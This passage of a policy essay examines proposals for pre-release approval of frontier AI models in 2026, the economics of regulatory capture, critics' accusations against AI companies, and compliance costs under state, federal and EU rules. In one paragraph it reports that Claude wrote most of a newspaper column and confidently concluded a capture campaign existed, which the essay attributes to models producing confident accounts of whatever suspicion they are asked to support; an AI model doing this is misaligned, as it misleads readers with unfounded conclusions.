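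| Anthropic's framework | The developer, then an outside evaluator | Whether significant risk remains | Release |
| The Frontier Act | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Benefits against catastrophic risk | Release |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No pass mark | Release |

Only Sanders and Casar's bill is an approval system in the strict sense. The Frontier Act would create a registration system: large developers could not operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but officials would have no power to reject a complete statement. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the Frontier Act has six sponsors, three from each party, and that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day they introduced it.

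In his June essay, Amodei proposed a system closer to aviation regulation, in which AI models would have to pass technical tests and the government would block or reverse the release of any that failed. Before then he had supported only disclosure rules, because he feared that a law written too early would impose useless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He thought the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, showed that stronger rules were now needed.

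The framework that Anthropic published with the essay is milder than aircraft certification. The FAA must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. Anthropic's recommended rules would let a developer release a model along with a published account of its tests, without waiting for the evaluator's verdict. The framework lists powers to stop a model separately, as options. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to ask a court for each of these, and might have to rely on the published evaluations instead of its own view of the risk.

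Those limits would protect companies from an arbitrary or politically motivated official. They would also leave the agency powerless if its own experts noticed something an evaluator had missed. Still, Anthropic's plan went further than the one OpenAI had published eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a release.

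By November, Amodei wanted checks to begin much earlier in a model's life. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes his proposed law, which would require companies to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, the government could block it, and evaluators would work inside the company. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before moving on to greater capabilities. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that they would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, and that regulators could extend the wait.

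The earlier checks are a clear improvement on the June plan, because a test at release would have missed the unreleased model mainly responsible for July's attack on Hugging Face. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, still thinks the waiting period is too short and says the plan would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement. Access is also a practical problem. Thezvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have held back some of the employee-like access they promised evaluators, partly to protect their trade secrets.

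In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms must join and fund FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises its rules. Such a body could pay salaries that attract AI specialists and could change its tests faster than a government department. However, FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm dominates it. A body for frontier AI might have five or six, and each would know whose product a new rule would delay. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, would avoid that problem by having the government review models.

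### Restrictions without a statute

The Trump administration has chosen a voluntary approach, at least formally. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

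Early access is meant to let operators of essential services find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same model. Officials and the developer together choose the trusted partners who receive it. But the order sets no standard that a model must meet before release, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use the order as the legal basis for a licence, although Congress could still create one.

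That same month the administration restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI by executive action, which critics called regulation without a statute. By August, ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing" frontier releases on "unspecified criteria". ARI wants stricter federal control of AI than the administration does, so it has no obvious reason to object to restrictions in general.

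If ARI is right, the United States already has a kind of pre-release approval, but developers cannot know in advance what would satisfy the officials, and the public cannot check whether two rivals with similar models get the same treatment. In 2026, informal White House approval may be a more realistic alternative to licensing than the unregulated market critics often compare it with.

The Frontier Act would make its emergency orders the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on those grounds. But an official could avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage or a risk that was serious but not imminent.

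### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. To compare the two mistakes, let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss if the regulator approves it and it is, and D the cost of delaying a model that turns out to be safe. If the delay would be long enough to find and fix the danger, the regulator should hold the model back when

p × L > (1 − p) × D.

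Suppose delaying a safe model for three months would cost society $5 billion in lost benefits. If the worst outcome is a $1 trillion disaster, the regulator should delay any model with more than about a 0.5% chance of causing it. If the worst outcome is $1 billion in damage, the minimum property loss for a catastrophe under the Frontier Act, delay makes sense only when the chance exceeds 83%. Requiring approval before release is therefore sensible for enormous harms, but usually wasteful for harms that a company could pay for afterwards.

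The result also depends on how good the tests are. Suppose a regulator uses either a weak test or a stronger one on 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, and delays every model that fails. Both tests wrongly fail a tenth of the safe models, but the weak one catches only half of the dangerous ones.

| | Good test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught, out of 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Safe models delayed, out of 980 | 98 | 98 |
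| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Chance that a model that fails is dangerous | 16% | 9% |

For the trillion-dollar disaster, the regulator can approve models that pass the good test, since 0.2% is below its limit of 0.5%. It should not approve models that pass the weak test, so an agency relying on that test would have to either halt everything or issue certificates that meant little. In both columns, most models that fail are safe, so companies would often have good reason to complain.

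With only a handful of frontier models to review each year and, hopefully, no catastrophes, a regulator could not learn from experience how often its tests fail. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose later, so case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerously with "a stamp of approval".

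Regulators are also more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence. She became a national hero because the United States escaped most of the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere. An official who delays a useful medicine rarely faces the families of those who died waiting, because few of them know that the delay was responsible. An AI regulator would probably lean towards caution for the same reason. That bias would help guard against extinction, but it would be harmful if the agency's powers spread to ordinary products.

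### Can drug-style approval work for AI?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell compared the regulation of AI with that of medicines in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They used "approval regulation" to mean a system in which a company must run experiments to a required standard and the government decides whether to license the product based at least partly on the results. They concluded that a simple copy of this system would be a poor fit for frontier AI.

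A drug's molecule stays the same, but a model's abilities change when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. A clinical trial can measure a drug's side effects in a few thousand patients, but no comparable trial can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe. AI risks can also spread beyond the users who accepted them. Responsibility is divided among the company that trains a model, others that adapt it and the people who use it, so the applicant may not control what happens later. Carpenter and Ezell thought better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems, and they did not rule out approval.

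The 2026 proposals address a few of these problems. The Frontier Act's emergency orders would cover modified versions of a model and new models trained largely on its output. Most of the proposals first require incident reports and outside evaluations, which would provide the sort of experience Carpenter and Ezell had in mind. The problem of experiments remains, and it is the most serious one because an approval can only be as reliable as the evidence supporting it.

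Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea more firmly in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). The cost of training a model with a given ability keeps falling, so a government trying to keep that ability from criminals would have to control ever smaller developers. Licensing might also leave thousands of products relying on a few approved models, and a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. They prefer to protect the likely targets, for example by making software harder to attack. In their later work, *AI as Normal Technology*, they propose this kind of resilience as the main answer to catastrophic risk, and warn that drastic measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

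They are right that a licence cannot keep a capability rare for long. If open models follow the best closed ones by about four months, licensing a model with a new hacking ability does little to stop criminals from having something similar a few months later. But a review could still identify the ability before it spreads and give software makers time to fix the flaws it could exploit, as Executive Order 14409 is supposed to do. Their argument is also weaker when the risk is loss of control, which can happen inside the first company to build a system, before any criminal has a copy.

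David Sacks objects on more practical grounds, calling pre-release approval a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments where Americans queue for their driving licences. Amodei gives this objection some support. In the same essay that recommends treating AI like aircraft and drugs, he complains that a new medicine typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most drugs will fail. ChatGPT was four years old in November 2026, so an AI regulator that took nearly as long would still be examining models after they had become obsolete.

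Much of the time it takes to approve a drug is spent on trials, and AI has no equivalent that takes as long, so the queue for a model would be far shorter. But even a three-month review would use up most of a four-month lead, and an agency short of specialists might take longer. A statutory deadline would help, but legislators would have to decide what happens when the agency misses it. Releasing the model automatically could let dangerous models through when the agency is overworked, while holding it until the review is finished would create the queue Sacks warns about.

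A company can usually begin testing a drug on people 30 days after applying to the FDA, unless the agency objects, but it cannot sell the drug without the agency's explicit approval. A law on AI could similarly require a fixed wait before a developer uses a new model internally and a formal approval before it releases the model to the public. The agency would need enough expert staff to find a serious danger during the wait, because the developer could proceed once it ended unless the agency had objected.

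## What is regulatory capture, and who says it is happening here?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or part of it, gets legislators or officials to serve its interests at the public's expense. Any company that could steer an agency with the power to approve or delay AI models would benefit greatly. Critics have made the accusation of capture against many of the proposals for frontier AI, though some critics mean opposite things by it.

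The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler. Many economists of his time thought governments regulated industries mainly to protect the public. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which gets most of the benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but nearly everyone who uses it now draws on him.

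### Why a company might want a rule

Stigler thought an industry could ask the state for four things: money, control over who enters the market, action against rival products (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) and fixed prices. Control over entry was often worth more than money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which he said cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. The industry would have been just as happy with half that sum in cash, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every new one.

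The $5 billion came to about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans, which is too little to start a campaign over. Stigler took this part of his theory from the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that a compact group organises more easily than a large, scattered one (ProMarket, 2021). The frontier AI companies are a very compact group.

Stigler also saw limits to what an industry could get from regulation. Official procedures are slow and expensive, and politics gives outsiders a say in the industry's affairs. Small firms also gain more influence than they would have in an open market. For example, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%. People who cite Stigler against AI regulation rarely mention this advantage for small firms, though he thought it typical of industries with many firms, and frontier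 AI has few.

Sam Peltzman, a fellow Chicago economist, amended the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). He treats the regulator as a politician who needs support from consumers as well as producers to stay in office. This politician won't give an industry everything it asks for, and will sometimes vote for rules that hurt it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes his later view that even rules that improve safety can reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford the tests the FDA requires more easily than small innovators can, and many small American banks disappeared because of the costs of the 2010 financial reforms.

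A company can profit from a rule that costs it money, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a large company sells 100 million subscriptions a year and a new safety rule costs it $100 million, or $1 per subscription. Its smaller rivals have fewer customers to spread the cost over, so they pay $3 per subscription and raise their prices by $2. If the large company also raises its price by $2 and keeps its customers, it takes in an extra $200 million and comes out $100 million ahead. A company gains whenever a rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own cost per unit, provided the company doesn't lose many sales.

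Bruce Yandle came across such companies when he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s. He had expected industry to oppose costly rules, but some of its representatives were afraid he would get rid of the rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he compared this with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which made it respectable to vote for them, and bootleggers supported them because they made money selling illegal alcohol while the bars were shut.

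In Yandle's story, the Baptists are sincere and need not conspire with the bootleggers or even speak to them. The story leaves open whether the Baptists were right about alcohol. Likewise, commentators who call AI safety campaigners Baptists are making a claim about who else might profit from a rule, not about whether AI is dangerous.

### Laws, agencies and experts

An industry can capture a law while legislators are writing it. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they competed with the railways by serving two or more railway stations. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds. Stigler considered it "incontrovertible" that the railways had influenced these rules. Anyone can look for this kind of capture by reading the text of a law.

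An agency may instead begin independently and gradually come to favour the companies it supervises. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' regulator. He expected the commission to adopt "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it contains only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter.

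An industry can also influence the experts officials depend on. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance about AI turn to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests at stake. The same worry applies to evaluators. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative claims that it gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

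If the claim about funding is right, Anthropic's friends could influence METR, but that doesn't show that they have. METR's report on the July attack doesn't help much to settle the question, because it embarrassed OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and Anthropic's friends would have had little reason to prevent that. A law that gave evaluators permanent access and secure public funding would answer Gyges better than any assurance about the evaluators' character.

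### The airlines' regulator

The usual example of a captured agency is the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. Congress set up the system in 1938 with the support of the airlines' trade association. Stigler noted that in its first 33 years the board had not let a single new trunk airline (a major long-distance carrier) start up. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter the industry and granted none.

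This raised fares for passengers. Within California, where the board had no power over fares, a flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost about half as much as one of similar length between Boston and Washington. Townhall cites the board as a clear case of an industry taking control of its regulator, and officials said much the same at the time. Donald Baker of the Justice Department told senators in 1975 that regulatory agencies generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they were supposed to regulate.

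Carpenter and Moss think the board is probably the closest any American case comes to meeting their standard of proof, but they still find the evidence insufficient. Critics had a strong case that the board's policy harmed passengers and protected airlines, but they had much more trouble proving that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy. The 1938 law required the board to promote air transport as well as regulate it, so its members may have believed they were doing their job when they shielded existing carriers from competition.

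Stigler's theory also fits the end of airline regulation badly. In 1978 Congress passed a law phasing out the board's control of routes and fares, although most of the big airlines had fought to keep it, so an industry can evidently lose a regulator it has captured. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler’s Economic Theory of Regulation* points out that a theory in which incumbents use regulation to keep out competitors does not easily explain why those rules disappeared in airlines, trucking and telecommunications. Yandle attributes deregulation to higher fuel prices, new aircraft, population shifts and well-publicised research, along with individuals such as Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the board in its last years of power.

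### What would prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss wrote their standard because they thought people diagnosed capture too casually. Someone who claims that an industry has captured a regulation should do three things:

- say what the public interest is, in terms definite enough for others to dispute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

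Evidence that a company benefits from a rule meets none of these requirements on its own, because every regulation makes somebody richer. Carpenter and Moss criticise the economist Kip Viscusi for treating such a benefit as evidence of capture in the case of limits on cotton dust in American textile mills. The large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and he took this as a sign that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Inertia or public support could equally explain why the rule survived.

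Motive is not enough to show capture either. Carpenter and Moss quote a character of the crime novelist P. D. James, who observes that every death is suspicious "if one looked only at motive".

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition "exceptionally demanding", since people rarely agree on what the public interest is. Companies also seldom write down that they mean to harm it. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real capture, so evidence that falls short of it doesn't rule out capture by the industry.

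They also distinguish between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, and weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose an AI rule prevents $10 billion of harm a year, but the largest companies have shaped it so that it also costs consumers $3 billion in higher prices. This is weak capture, because the public is still better off than it would be with no rule, though a rule without the companies' influence would be better. Critics who demand repeal as soon as they find industry influence haven't checked whether the public would be better off without the rule.

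### The charge against the AI companies

The accusation usually takes this form:

1. The leading AI companies would gain from rules that burden their rivals.
2. They are shaping the rules through their proposals, their lobbying and their ties to experts.
3. The rules would therefore serve the companies and not the public.

The first two steps, about motive and action, could both be true without the third, so critics also have to show that the rules themselves are bad. To do that, they need a view of how dangerous AI is. If frontier models could kill millions of people, a licence might be well worth having even if it drove out a few small developers.

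#### 2023: the open-source critics

The charge spread quickly after Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023. The following month, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the heads of AI companies as bootleggers who wanted a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from competition by startups and open-source software.

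That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He warned that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI.

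These critics also had commercial interests. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, Ng runs a fund that builds them, and LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving away its models. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser, and include statements by Andreessen and LeCun among their examples.

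#### 2025 and 2026: the conservative critics

In October 2025 Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described his fear of where AI was heading. Sacks said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state laws that was damaging startups. His challenge to Altman and Amodei in September 2026 was more conditional.

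That autumn, the investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, dismissed the industry's warnings as self-serving "hype and puffery", according to Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*. The American Conservative compared Amodei's plan with one that the president of General Electric promoted during the Great Depression, in which government-backed trade associations would have kept prices high. It suggested that companies losing money on ever larger training runs would welcome an agreement that let them all spend less. This is one of the critics' better arguments, because even a company with no fear of startups might like pacing for this reason.

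Erick Erickson's column in Townhall focused on money, saying that investors in Anthropic such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also fund groups that want the government to regulate AI. At the end, he revealed that Anthropic's own model, Claude, had written nearly all of the column and had concluded that there was a well-orchestrated campaign for capture. Claude's conclusion adds no evidence, since a model asked to connect the facts behind a suspicion will usually produce a confident account of it.

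Malone News (2026) based its argument on timing. Within eight days in September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, OpenAI called for national regulation, and Amodei published his essay, which three rival executives endorsed within hours. The newsletter concluded that the executives must have known what was coming. They may have, but people who have argued about the same subject for years can also agree quickly. Goble, who shares the worry about incumbents, points out that timing alone is not evidence of coordination.

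### How the accused have answered

Altman had tried to preempt the accusation in May 2023. Two days after the Senate hearing, he wrote that regulatory capture was bad and that governments should not regulate models below a high capability threshold. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments.

Amodei gave his fullest reply a week after Sacks's attack in October 2025, writing that damaging startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. He said the company preferred a single national standard and had backed the state law because Congress had not passed one.

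The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden small firms with paperwork. Amodei's argument about customers is weaker. A startup that builds a legal assistant on Claude pays Anthropic, while a startup that trains its own frontier model competes with it, so Anthropic could gain by helping the first kind and obstructing the second. Amodei's reply also concerned a disclosure law, so it can't settle how to judge the much stronger measures he proposed a year later.

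*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator and takes the danger of capture seriously. Even so, it finds that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that shut out competitors, though they have often exploited existing rules. It also expects pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, who all have reason to want a regulator that protects them from AI.

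### Does it matter who is speaking?

A speaker's interest affects how much a warning is worth as evidence, but it can't make the warning false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models will be dangerous, and then a disinterested expert warns that they will be. If the expert had a 90% chance of giving that warning if the models were dangerous and a 10% chance if they weren't, the listener's estimate should rise to 50%.

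Now suppose the alarm comes from a chief executive whose company would profit from new rules. He would also raise it 90% of the time if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it were not. The estimate should then rise from 10% to only about 14%. If self-interest would lead him to sound the alarm equally often either way, his warning is worthless as evidence, and the estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall.

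Burry's remark may therefore be a good reason to discount what Amodei says about risk, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that other people have produced. Geoffrey Hinton made this point to Ng in 2023, noting that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. What Andreessen says about risk should be discounted too, because he would probably call the danger exaggerated whether or not it was.

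### Capture in the other direction

Critics on the left agree that the companies have too much influence over the rules, but most fear rules that are too weak. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic and that the company could revise any that got in its way. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

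*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companies' influence over regulation as a threat to the rule of law. The researchers searched news coverage of major AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The Edinburgh article likens the methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News articles can show that companies tried to influence policy, but they are much weaker evidence that the companies changed it, and Carpenter and Moss would want evidence of that change.

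Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules "corrosive capture", and they think much of the public discussion of capture in recent decades has been about this kind. Sacks, who fears a licensing agency, and Karpf, who fears having no effective agency, can therefore use the same word. A company could also want both strict rules for its rivals and loose ones for itself.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews about industry influence with people who work on AI policy, mostly in the United States. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and experts at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None of those the researchers approached worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewees picked the ways of influencing policy that mattered most at the time from a list.

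| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby at private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research or supply the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Trade on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
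| Media capture | Sponsor coverage and cultivate journalists | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the most common channel of capture and the hardest to object to. Companies set the agenda when they tell officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, and also when they publish their own safety policies. One interviewee thought that voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Another suggested that large companies like to see their existing practices become law, because complying costs them little extra, while their competitors must catch up. Safety campaigners can reasonably welcome the same law because it sets a minimum standard for every developer.

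Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. When asked what capture would look like, the majority worried about weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies and attempts to shift duties from model developers to the businesses that use the models. Two interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral.

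The sample was small and not random, and the counts show how many people considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The study also deliberately left out cases where industry influence might have done good. The study is still decent evidence about the methods companies used in early 2024, before the United States had any law aimed at frontier models.

Only three interviewees raised the fear that Sacks and Andreessen have made famous, that AI companies would use regulation to hold back competitors. Two of the three played it down. One thought extra barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other thought AI developers had no reason to protect themselves from competitors yet, because their products were not yet profitable. That second reason is weaker now, since according to Karpf, by September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit two quarters in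 a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

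## Would the proposed rules protect the leading companies from competition?

A rule's effect on competition depends on who has to pay, who has to wait and who can no longer offer a product, whatever the leading AI companies intend. A company can benefit from a rule it never asked for, or lobby for one that ends up helping its rivals.

### What compliance costs

Complying with a safety rule takes roughly the same work at any developer. Even a company with few customers has to write the safety plan, run the tests, deal with the auditor and file the reports. If this costs $10 million a year, a company with $20 million in annual revenue would spend half of it on compliance, one with $500 million would spend 2%, and one with $65 billion would spend 0.015%.

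The $10 million is an assumption, because published estimates are scarce. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several language models to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with a draft of New York's RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $150 an hour, even the highest estimate comes to about $420,000.

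Rinehart opposed the bill, so he had no motive to understate the cost. But his method produces guesses, and he didn't estimate the cost of the audits that the draft required. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from AEI, the free-market think tank that published his article, calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable".

Outside evaluators could cost far more. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to put evaluators inside Anthropic. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A legal requirement might cost less, because Anthropic is spending this money voluntarily and some of it will build capacity that other developers can use.

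| Yearly cost | Share of $20 million revenue | Share of $500 million | Share of $65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $420,000 (Rinehart's highest estimate, at $150 an hour) | 2% | 0.08% | 0.0006% |
| $10 million (illustrative) | 50% | 2% | 0.015% |
| $200 million (Anthropic's share of the Accenture plan) | 1,000% | 40% | 0.3% |

Revenue can be a misleading measure of what a startup can afford, because startups mostly spend their investors' money. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at about $100 million, using data from 2024. A founder who can raise that much can probably raise another $10 million for compliance, but another $200 million a year would be a serious obstacle. Paperwork alone is therefore unlikely to stop anyone from developing frontier models, but a law that made every developer pay for evaluators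 on Anthropic's scale might.

Fines can also burden smaller companies more. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which a company with $65 billion in annual revenue earns in about eight minutes, while a company with $500 million takes more than 17 hours. The European Union instead caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage cap is equally burdensome for large and medium-sized companies, and a fine of that size is too large for a leading company to treat as a minor expense.

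### Who has to comply

Lawmakers can spare small companies most of these costs by exempting them. The table below shows the main thresholds. Those for the three states come from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), and those for the Frontier Act come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the names in the last column are based on estimates.

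| Rule | Training compute | Size of company | Probably covered today |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | 10^25 | No test | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and smaller developers such as Mistral |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the past year | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | As in California; universities exempt | The same five |
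| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 | As in California | The same five |
| Frontier Act, large developers | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years | The same five |
| Frontier Act, very large developers | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in three years | Probably the same five |

These thresholds apply to the heavier duties. SB 53 and the Frontier Act also place lighter duties, such as publishing a report on each new model, on any developer above the compute threshold. Among the state laws, only Illinois's requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme.

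The EU's law is the most likely to burden a small developer, because it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, regardless of the developer's revenue. A developer can contest that presumption. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level.

The charge of protecting incumbents doesn't fit the American thresholds well, because the companies accused of capture would bear the costs, while nearly everyone else would bear few or none. A costly rule helps a leading company by forcing its rivals to raise their prices. Exempt rivals wouldn't have to, so a leader that raised its own prices would lose customers to them.

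An exemption still leaves companies just above the threshold with a disproportionate burden. At $10 million a year, a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue pays 2% of it, about 130 times the leader's share. Such a company is also more likely to threaten the leader than an exempt startup, which may well be one of the leader's customers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state, concedes that thresholds are imperfect because most risks vary continuously. Duties that rose gradually with revenue would make the increase less abrupt. The Frontier Act's two tiers do this to some extent, though they may currently separate very few companies.

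The details also affect how the rules treat a well-funded newcomer. A startup might earn $20 million a year and spend $1 billion of its investors' money on AI over three years. California would normally exempt it from the heavier duties, but the Frontier Act would count it as a large developer because it earned $60 million in that time. A $10 million annual compliance cost would take half of its revenue but only 3% of its average annual AI spending. If the startup had no product and therefore no revenue, like the research company Safe Superintelligence in 2025, it would stay out of the large tier however much it spent.

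Anthropic's framework would close that gap by covering any developer that meets either a revenue test or a spending test. This is stricter on newcomers than SB 53, and a critic could call it self-serving. But there is a good safety reason for the spending test, because a laboratory with billions of dollars and no customers may be just as dangerous as one with a popular chatbot.

A startup's investors may also affect whether it is exempt. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, "potentially including major investors". If courts read the law that broadly, a startup could lose its exemption by accepting money from a large technology company. The Frontier Act defines an affiliate by control, which would usually exclude investors with small stakes.

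#### Thresholds that can only rise

As chips and training methods improve, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations. KPMG expects the number of companies and models above the state thresholds to grow rapidly by 2030. Epoch AI finds that regulators will have to either handle many models or keep raising compute thresholds.

Under the text of the Frontier Act that the U.S. House of Representatives published, the under secretary of commerce for AI security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. This protects small companies from rules that gradually spread to them, whereas an incumbent seeking protection from competition would want the opposite. But it creates a problem for safety, because a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. A better arrangement would let officials lower the compute threshold while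 the revenue and spending tests continued to protect small developers.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Rules on frontier AI are too new to have had a measurable effect on competition, but economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg looked at the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and other services. These suppliers usually handle visitors' personal data, so a website that uses many of them takes on more legal risk.

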